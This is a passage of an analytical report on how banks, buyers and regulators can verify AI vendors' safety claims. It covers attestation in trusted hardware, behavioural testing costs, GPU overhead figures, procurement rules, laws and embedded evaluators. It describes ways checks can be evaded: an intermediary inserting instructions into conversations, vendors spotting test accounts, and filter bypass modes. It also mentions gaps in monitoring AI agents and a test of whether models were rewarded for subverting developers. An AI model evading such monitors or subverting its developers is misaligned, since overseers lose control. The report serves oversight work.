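Volunteers do much of the checking instead. They compare hashes and look for anything the operator could change without affecting the attestation. The second task was harder in the cases Miller describes.

Venice, for example, advertises end-to-end encryption, meaning that only the user and the protected machine should be able to read a conversation. A researcher known as KTibow found that the key used to encrypt the answers travelled outside the encrypted part of the message, where Venice's server rewrote it on every request. An insider at Venice, or someone who broke into its servers, could therefore have substituted another key and read the answers. KTibow also reported that the design let Venice or Phala insert text into a user's conversation. Four volunteer reviews of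 the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the problem with the key.

Inserted text, which is a privacy problem for Venice's users, would be a safety problem for ALICE's bank, because an intermediary that can add instructions to a conversation can change the served system without changing the attested code.

### From a privacy promise to a safety claim

If ALICE moved its financial adviser to a private-inference service, the bank would have good evidence about who could read its questions, but it would need several additions to learn anything about the filter.

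First, the filter and its settings would have to be part of the attested software. Private inference almost forces this, because the provider sees only encrypted text outside the TEE. Other safety measures would have to move inside the TEE as well. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to monitor for abuse, and that Google's standard period is 90 days. ChatGPT's alerts to parents depend on staff reading flagged conversations. A service that hides conversations from its staff would have to drop checks like these, automate them inside the TEE, or build in an exception and tell users about it.

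Every route to the model would also have to pass through the filter. A bypass mode like Phala's would defeat this, so the measurement would have to show whether one was on. The software would then have to sign each question and answer, as in Proof-of-Guardrail, because the bank wants to know what happened after a prompt was sent, whereas a privacy-conscious customer mainly needs to check the machine beforehand.

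The last addition is a way to get the evidence to someone other than the user. In private inference, the person who checks the attestation is usually the person it protects. The user of a filtered service, however, may be happy for the filter to be missing, particularly if it exists to stop that user from getting help with a crime. NEAR AI even advertises "private, uncensored models" for finding security vulnerabilities. Evidence about the filter would therefore have to reach a bank, a parent or a regulator, ideally without revealing the conversation. Current private-inference services check attestations mainly on the user's own device.

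## What each kind of check costs

Attestation costs the vendor more than the customer, because the vendor has to build an attested service and run it on somewhat slower machines, after which customers can check the evidence almost for free. With behavioural testing, most of the cost falls on the customer, who can start without the vendor's help but has to pay for queries, grading and expert time, and pay again whenever the service may have changed.

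### The two prototypes

Proof-of-Guardrail makes users wait longer. Sahara AI found that generating and checking answers took 25% to 38% longer in the TEE than on an ordinary machine. Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and a customer could verify it in 5 milliseconds. The percentages are rough because both set-ups sent their requests to outside models whose speed varies. On one set of prompts, answers in the TEE took 2.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds.

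The guardrail can add far more delay than the attestation. Loki, the fact-checking tool, took 16 seconds per answer without a TEE and 20 seconds with one.

Sahara AI also reports an 18.5-fold rise in the hourly price, from $0.0104 to $0.192, but this compares two different sizes of machine. The cheaper one is a very small Amazon server that can run only the agent. The enclave needs a larger machine because the guardrail, its libraries and an operating system must all fit in memory. Schnabl and colleagues list the same larger machine without an enclave at $0.19 an hour, so the increase comes from the machine's size. For a server that runs constantly, the increase is about $133 a month.

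Attestable Audits reports costs of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave, $2.61 on a plain processor with the same number of cores, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was 2.2 times as expensive as the plain processor and 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the enclave-to-GPU ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the plain processor with the GPU. Even the corrected ratio is not an exact comparison, because the GPU ran a 16-bit model and the processors ran a 4-bit one.

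Little of this cost comes from the TEE's protection. The enclave was only 10% slower than the plain processor, but it needed a machine that cost twice as much. Most of the rest is the cost of running a language model without a GPU. That cost also depends on the processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) used Intel chips with built-in matrix hardware and found that processor TEEs can sometimes be more cost-effective than GPU ones.

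For an occasional audit, speed may matter more than price. At the enclave's rate, running 500 questions averaging 600 tokens each, including the answers, would cost about $17 but take 45 hours.

### Large models on GPUs

A TEE barely slows the calculations inside a GPU. Most of the delay arises when the processor sends data or commands to the GPU, because the system has to encrypt them and pass them through a staging area. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that each command to a B200 GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. This gives a simple estimate:

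extra time per step = commands per step × 12 microseconds

In each step, the model writes one token for every request it is handling. In one test, a step involved about 185 commands, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and replaying them as a single command. In a synthetic test, that cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

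A busy server spreads the fixed overhead of a trusted execution environment (TEE) over many requests. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 GPU and measured throughput, the number of tokens the server produces per second. The TEE reduced throughput by 15.4% when the server handled one request at a time and by 2.9% when it handled 64 at once.

Other tests of fairly small models found larger losses. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one. These are percentages of the slower speed, so they measure how much extra capacity a vendor would need. As percentages of normal speed, the losses were 15.0% and 17.5%. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of 35% to 63% for an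 8-billion-parameter model. This may also be a percentage of the slower speed, because the delay between tokens rose by similar percentages. If so, the loss was about 26% to 39% of normal speed.

Some much larger models lose less performance. Asad and Grunseid served a 229-billion-parameter model with a loss of about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on a 397-billion-parameter model, so the "98% of performance" in the subtitle of its write-up describes its better results.

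Two companies that run TEE services, Phala and Tinfoil, have published less favourable figures. Yin and Wang (2026) tested several models for Phala in *The Serialized Bridge* and found losses of 1.1% to 27.6%. They conclude that no single percentage describes the overhead. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Tinfoil's Verma and Drean (2026) found that the delay between tokens rose by about 1% to more than 100%, depending on the software and the load.

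| Source | Hardware | Model | Baseline | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahara AI | AWS Nitro Enclave | Agent and guardrails that call outside models | Same tasks without a TEE | 25% to 38% more delay |
| Schnabl and colleagues | AWS Nitro Enclave, 4 cores | 8 billion parameters, 4-bit | Same model on 4 ordinary cores | 2.2 times the price per token |
| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | 8 billion | TEE off | 2.9% to 15.4% lower throughput |
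| Wang and colleagues (Mozilla) | One H100 | 7 and 30 billion | TEE off | 15.0% and 17.5% lower throughput |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 8 billion | TEE off | 35% to 63% throughput overhead, as reported |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | 26 to 120 billion | TEE off | 1.1% to 27.6% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean | One or eight B300s | Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6 | TEE off | About 1% to over 100% more delay per token |
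| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | 229 billion | TEE off | About 1.5% and 3% lower throughput |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | 397 billion | TEE off | 1.0% to 7.5% lower throughput |

A buyer can loosely compare the throughput figures, which measure roughly the same thing, but the figures for delay and price belong in separate comparisons. Because the software and workloads also differed, the throughput figures do not show that large models or newer GPUs inherently lose less throughput when protected. On a single B200, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 34% to 39% for one model with standard software, and typically about 1% or less for another after they patched the software. On eight GPUs, the loss fell from 14% to 1% as answers lengthened from 256 to 2,048 tokens.

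Throughput is also a poor measure of how much protection slows a guardrail model that returns a one-word verdict. The delay before the first token is more relevant. It rose by 9% to 16% in tests by Cai and colleagues, by 22% and 28% in Mozilla's, and by 11% to 38% in those by Schambach and colleagues.

The bank in the earlier example would want every answer signed, but none of these GPU tests includes that overhead. They mostly cover services that attest once, at startup. Schambach and colleagues timed that step at 1.16 seconds, though they skipped some checks and ran the verifier on the same machine, so a real check over a network would probably take longer. Loading the model can take much longer than attesting it. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with the default software, and 8.4 seconds after they redesigned the process.

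These penalties are all small compared with those of the mathematical proofs described earlier, which take roughly 40 to 90 times as long as running the model.

### A monthly behavioural test

The queries in a behavioural test can be very cheap. The audits by Gao and colleagues, for example, cost less than a dollar each. A safety test costs more because somebody has to judge whether the answers are acceptable.

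Suppose a bank sends ALICE's service 300 prompts, five times each, every month, which produces 1,500 answers. The table is based on 600 tokens per prompt and answer, and $10 per million tokens for both the service and the model that grades its answers. It also includes the cost of an expert, paid $60 an hour, who spends two minutes checking each of 150 answers. These prices and times are round numbers for illustration, not vendor quotes.

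| Part of the test | Amount each month | Cost per month | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 900,000 tokens | $9 | $108 |
| Grading by a model | 1.5 million tokens | $15 | $180 |
| Expert check of one answer in ten | 5 hours | $300 | $3,600 |
| Total | | $324 | $3,888 |

The expert's time makes up more than 90% of the total. If the service wrote long reasoning before each answer and used ten times as many tokens, the queries would still cost only $90 a month. Grading all 1,500 answers would take the expert 50 hours and cost $3,000.

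Writing the prompts costs extra. At ten minutes each, 300 new prompts would take another 50 hours. A bank could avoid this cost by reusing its prompts, but a vendor could learn to recognise them.

The five repeats help show whether the service answers consistently, but 300 prompts run five times each don't count as 1,500 independent trials. By the earlier calculation, ruling out failure rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 different prompts. Running those with the same repeats and checks would raise the monthly cost to $3,240.

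To detect model substitution as well, the bank would need a trusted copy of the model for most of the statistical tests described earlier. Running a small open model adds little to the cost. At the GPU price Schnabl and colleagues paid, generating 900,000 tokens from an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $1. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs a server with several GPUs, and the bank can't get a copy of a closed model.

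A monthly schedule also leaves gaps, because vendors don't always announce updates. The bank could run the automated parts daily for about $720 a month and call in the expert only when the results changed.

### Who pays

Before anyone can check an attestation, the vendor has to move its service into TEEs, make its builds reproducible and publish the code that customers need to examine. None of the performance studies estimates the cost of this engineering, which can be substantial. In the AVERI audit described earlier, Google left some code closed because replacing it would have taken too much work.

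Once the attestation system exists, another customer adds very little cost. Somebody still has to review each new version of the code, but many customers can rely on the same review. If 100 banks each ran the monthly behavioural test, they would together spend $32,400 a month. ALICE would pay the extra $133 a month for its larger server whether one bank or 100 checked its attestations, although heavy traffic would require more servers.

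The two checks provide different information, so the cheaper one can't simply replace the other. Banks could share one behavioural test, but its results might not apply to a bank that used a different route or settings. Wider sharing would also give ALICE more chances to learn the questions.

Schnabl and colleagues argue that attestable audits could shift costs from regulators with limited resources to AI developers, who may be better able to pay. That seems right for the cost of computing and much of the engineering. But a regulator would still need experts to choose the test and decide what score is good enough, and ALICE would probably pass some of its costs on to customers.

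A vendor also needs a reason to spend the money. Sahara AI expects that added confidence could justify the higher price for developers in markets with little trust. This is plausible for a small, little-known company, but Sahara AI gives no evidence that customers will pay more for an attested agent.

### Costs beyond the bill

Proof-of-Guardrail requires vendors to publish their guardrail. Competitors can then copy it, and users who want to evade it can study how it works. A vendor that sees its guardrail as a commercial advantage may consider publishing it a bigger drawback than the cost of the servers.

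Attestation can also slow urgent fixes. If researchers found a new way around ALICE's filter, ALICE would want to update the filter within hours. But customers would reject the new version until they had its reference value, and careful ones would wait for somebody to review the code.

Engineers also lose some useful tools. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode disables detailed timing and profiling of GPU programs, because these could leak protected data. It also blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, which makes it harder to spread a service over several machines. For its prototype, Sahara AI's team turned off streaming, the word-by-word display common in chatbots, so users had to wait for the complete answer. The team says that guardrails designed for streaming would also work with its method.

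Vendors can restrict testing. Cai and colleagues note that rate limits and budgets usually prevent auditors from repeating benchmarks many times. At ten requests a minute, the bank's 1,500 queries would take two and a half hours, and the 15,000 queries in the larger test would take 25 hours. A vendor's terms of service may also forbid some kinds of testing, and the vendor may suspend an account that sends hundreds of harmful requests because it looks like a criminal's. A tester who asks for permission can avoid a suspension, but the vendor then knows which account is being used for testing and could treat it better than others.

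Vendors can also withdraw information that tests depend on. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers removed or restricted an API feature after researchers showed it could reveal a model's full set of token probabilities. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers they surveyed returned no log probabilities. The providers may have had good reasons, such as protecting their models from copying, but auditors who relied on those probabilities would have needed another method.

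## What buyers and regulators can rely on

Suppose a vendor called ALICE claims in a brochure to a bank that it runs a named filter, serves a named model, passed a named safety audit and refuses harmful requests. Behavioural tests and attestation each support some of these claims better than others, and both leave gaps that the bank has to cover in its contract with ALICE.

### Four claims in a sales brochure

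| Claim | What a behavioural test can establish | What attestation can establish | What the contract has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We run filter X" | How often harmful answers get through, but not whether the filter is running | That the published filter checked each signed answer | Outages, unfiltered routes and notice of changes |
| "We serve model Y" | Often a complete swap, if the buyer has a trusted copy; seldom compression or a partial swap | Which weights are running, if the buyer knows the right hash | Which versions count as Y, and whether ALICE may use a fallback |
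| "Our system passed audit Z" | Whether the system does about as well today on similar questions | That certain weights got a certain score on a certain test | Which audit counts, and whether ALICE must disclose failed attempts |
| "We refuse harmful requests" | The failure rate on requests like the ones tried | Only that the tested system is still the one running | What counts as harmful, and how many failures are too many |

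The bank can get strong evidence for the filter claim if its own software rejects every answer that lacks a valid signature. Each check takes only milliseconds, and the checks would cover all of the bank's traffic, though not that of ALICE's other customers. The published code should withhold answers when the filter fails, but a filter outage would then stop the whole service, so the contract should say how much downtime the bank will accept. Without attestation, the bank depends on ALICE's promise that the filter is on, and it should at least get the right to inspect the logs and settings.

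If the weights are public, the bank can check the model claim by downloading them and calculating the hash itself. If they aren't, it has to trust ALICE that a particular hash belongs to the model in the safety report, unless an auditor recorded the hash during the tests. Attestation is still useful without public weights because it would show whether the model had changed since the bank's own tests.

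The bank can't confirm from outside that an audit took place, but it can ask the auditor. Schnabl and colleagues note that audits currently rely on contracts or manual processes. They add that their attested audits would prevent honest mistakes, such as mixing up two sets of results or deploying the wrong version of a model. Careless vendors are probably more common than fraudulent ones, so preventing mistakes may be more useful to most buyers than preventing fraud.

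The refusal claim is about behaviour, so testing provides the main evidence, and the contract needs to deal with the uncertainty in the result. Suppose it allows a failure rate of 1% and the bank tries 500 prompts. If ALICE gives 12 harmful answers, the Wilson interval runs from 1.4% to 4.1%, which is good evidence of a breach. If it gives seven, the interval runs from 0.7% to 2.9%, and the vendor could reasonably argue that the result was bad luck. To avoid this dispute, the two sides can agree in advance who chooses the prompts, how many to use, and how many failures count as a breach.

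### What public buyers ask for

Governments buy enough software to set their own terms. The US Office of Management and Budget sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. In memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025, it told agencies to write contracts that let them regularly monitor and evaluate an AI system's performance and risks. Vendors must also give notice before they add new AI features or components. The monitoring term gives an agency a basis for running behavioural tests. The notice requirement should help agencies learn of updates that vendors might otherwise make silently, but it relies on vendors to report them.

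A second OMB memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers large language models. It tells agencies to obtain an acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card; user guidance; and a way to report bad answers. The memorandum implements an executive order on ideological neutrality, so safety filters are not its main concern. The vendor writes the card, so it is useful for learning what the vendor claims but is weak evidence that those claims are true.

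The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, proposed an AI clause in March 2026. The draft would require contractors to disclose the AI systems they use and report security incidents within 72 hours.

European public bodies can use the EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025. The fuller version, written for high-risk systems, lets the buyer audit the supplier's compliance. British guidance is less demanding. The government's procurement policy note PPN 017 includes optional questions about bidders' use of AI, and its *AI Playbook* advises departments to test systems before and after deployment.

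None of these documents requires remote attestation. A public buyer could try to obtain it under a general right to audit or evaluate. But a vendor that has never built an attested service can't produce the evidence on request, so the buyer would need to ask for attestation before signing the contract.

### What EU and Californian law require

EU regulators can demand much more than a customer can. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the documents it has requested don't settle whether the company is complying, or when it is investigating risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. If a company refuses access, the Commission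 can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the AI Office had only API access, the company might recognise it, as it might any outside tester. Source code could reveal a rule that treats testers better, but it wouldn't show that the same code is answering the public. Article 92 doesn't mention attestation, although its phrase "other technical means" seems broad enough to include it.

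The Act's most demanding rules for general-purpose AI also concern the model more than the service around it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari compares this with the British approach and a revoked American order, and finds that none of the three imposes duties on inference, when a model answers users. A company like ALICE, which builds a service on someone else's model, could therefore switch off its own filter without changing anything these thresholds measure.

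The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators assess their riskiest models before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable in a young field, but it could leave many models without an independent evaluation.

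Signatories also agree that, after release, they will give independent evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safety measures. Comparing that version with the public one could help an evaluator work out what the safety measures contribute, which ordinary customers can rarely do. The Code doesn't require a company to prove that its customers receive the version the evaluators saw.

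California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars "frontier developers" from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Frontier developers are companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A statement doesn't violate the law if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

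SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false claim about a filter that blocks bioweapon instructions could fall under this definition, but one about ALICE's fact-checker would not. The good-faith exception would also protect many careless vendors, so the attorney general may need internal messages or a whistleblower to show what a company knew. The law protects employees who report such dangers.

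### How the FTC has challenged false AI claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US regulator of ordinary commercial claims. It treats an objective claim about a product as deceptive if the company lacked a reasonable basis for making it, so the FTC can win a case without establishing exactly which program ran.

In April 2025 the FTC announced a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC, independent testing put its accuracy on general-purpose content at 53%, little better than chance. The FTC also alleged that the model was trained to classify only academic writing, which would explain the poor result. The final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence.

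The complaint against IntelliVision, announced in December 2024, combined outside tests with facts from inside the company. IntelliVision had claimed that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias, but tests by the US standards agency NIST found that its error rates varied between groups. The company had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but the real number was about 100,000 people. Outside testers would have struggled to discover this from the software's outputs.

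A single failure can also be important evidence. Evolv sold AI scanners that it said would detect weapons in schools. In its November 2024 complaint, the FTC said a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing.

All three companies settled, so no court tested the evidence. The cases still suggest that behavioural testing works well for checking claims about a product's accuracy, but that checking claims about how it was built requires evidence from inside the company. If ALICE advertised a filter that it had switched off, the FTC could demand its documents and question its staff. That would probably expose the deception, but perhaps years after customers had relied on the claim.

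### Auditors with inside access

Regulators and AI companies have increasingly turned to auditors who can see more than a service's answers. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the best-known case for this, argues that outside queries can miss failures and reveal little about their causes. Auditors with access to the weights can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, examine the model's internal activity and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also recommends giving auditors access to documents, training data and the company's own test results. To prevent leaks, it suggests legal agreements and secure rooms on the company's premises.

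Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a risk may depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover all deployments. A customer can't establish coverage with a few test prompts or signed answers, but an auditor inside the company could trace every route to the model. The point about coverage is correct, though Apollo has an interest in the argument because it sells AI monitoring and has since become an embedded evaluator itself.

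In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people or competitors. METR sees the information instead and publishes its conclusions. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions in set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

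OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the company's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In earlier work inside OpenAI, METR tested the company's monitoring of its own AI agents and found gaps.

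The agreements differ in what the evaluators may publish.

| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of the published report | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 assessment at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether important findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
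| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will see the redacted parts. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

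Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a "formal attestation", meaning that OpenAI itself confirms the statement. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Cryptographic attestation instead relies on signatures from a chip, so a buyer who sees "attestation" in a contract should check which kind the vendor means.

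### How much survives redaction

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report under Anthropic's new policy, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

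A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, which she said was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Members of Parliament therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than trusting Anthropic's alone, but they can't check the evidence themselves.

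Earlier METR projects had fewer redactions, but not necessarily better terms. Anthropic could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers had worked only from a report that Anthropic wrote, so they had seen much less that the company might want to hide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four developers, and METR found that, except where the report noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to compare audits. Readers learn more from what the evaluators could see and whether their conclusions depend on information they had to leave out.

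Another weakness is that Anthropic is funding its own evaluation. It also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support them.

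A bank can't yet use any of this work to confirm a vendor's sales claim. OpenAI's first assessments are about models during training and internal use, and METR's October report is about the speed of research. None of them covers whether a content filter checked a particular answer to a customer. An inside auditor could investigate that, but the company could change the system the day after the visit. Attestation could show customers that the software the auditor examined was still running.

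### Should attestation be compulsory?

Much of the published support for attestation does not call for a law. The 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, for example, recommended work on secure hardware. Schnabl and colleagues present their design as an answer to verification problems in recent AI rules. In their example, an operator has to show a court, after an accident, that the model driving a car had passed its audit. Ordinary company records might not convince the other side, because the operator could have altered them.

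Ansari argues that regulators also need ways to check deployed systems, because rules that apply only to training miss capabilities a model gains later. A model can become more capable when, for example, a company gives it tools or lets it reason for longer. Attestation is one of the few methods that could connect a rule about a deployed system to its individual answers.

The first argument against a mandate is that the technology is immature. Ansari judged attested inference to be two to three years away. Even Ansari's top rating means only that a company uses the underlying technology in production, not that the evidence is good enough for a regulator. Schnabl and colleagues left two important protections out of their published protocols, preventing replayed messages and replacing old keys. They also complain of poor documentation and a lack of easy software libraries. The hardware and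 protocol attacks described earlier are another reason for caution.

This argument is stronger for large models than for small filters. A vendor can already attest a filter that fits on an ordinary rented server, so a requirement limited to advertised filters would be much easier for the industry to meet than one covering every model. Vendors whose filters depend on an outside service or on staff who read flagged conversations would still find it difficult.

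A mandate could also tie AI companies to a few chip makers. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar objection to attestation on personal computers in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003), warning that websites and software companies could use it to refuse anyone who didn't run the programs they preferred. An AI vendor would be attesting its own server, not a computer that reports on its user. But the worry about competition still applies, because a rule that accepted only certain chips would shut out vendors that used others, and the chip makers would decide whose certificates remained valid.

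Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which evidence to trust. They acknowledge that this weakens secrecy, since one broken system would be enough to leak the model or the test questions. Governments could also share the work of approving hardware by setting up common certification authorities and recognising one another's approvals, as Ansari notes. Buyers would then depend less on the chip makers' own assurances, though they would still need the makers' chips.

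The remaining objection is that people may read a valid signature as proof of safety, as Jin and colleagues warned. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a related problem about audits in general. She thinks outside groups could usefully verify companies' commitments, but worries that discussion of audits is ahead of the science. Companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

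Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes designing evaluations inside AI companies around claims that evaluators can verify or falsify. Apollo's work at OpenAI will test four such claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. A cryptographic hash could not establish whether that claim is true, but an evaluator can gather evidence for or against it.

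Cotra's objection is weaker against a claim like "we run filter X", which is specific enough for attestation to check. But a mandate could favour such claims because they are easy to check. ALICE could comply with a properly attested filter that misses half of all harmful answers, and customers might trust it more than a better filter from a vendor without attestation. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring vendors to publish the filter's measured error rates alongside the attestation, but it would first have to decide who runs the test and which errors matter.
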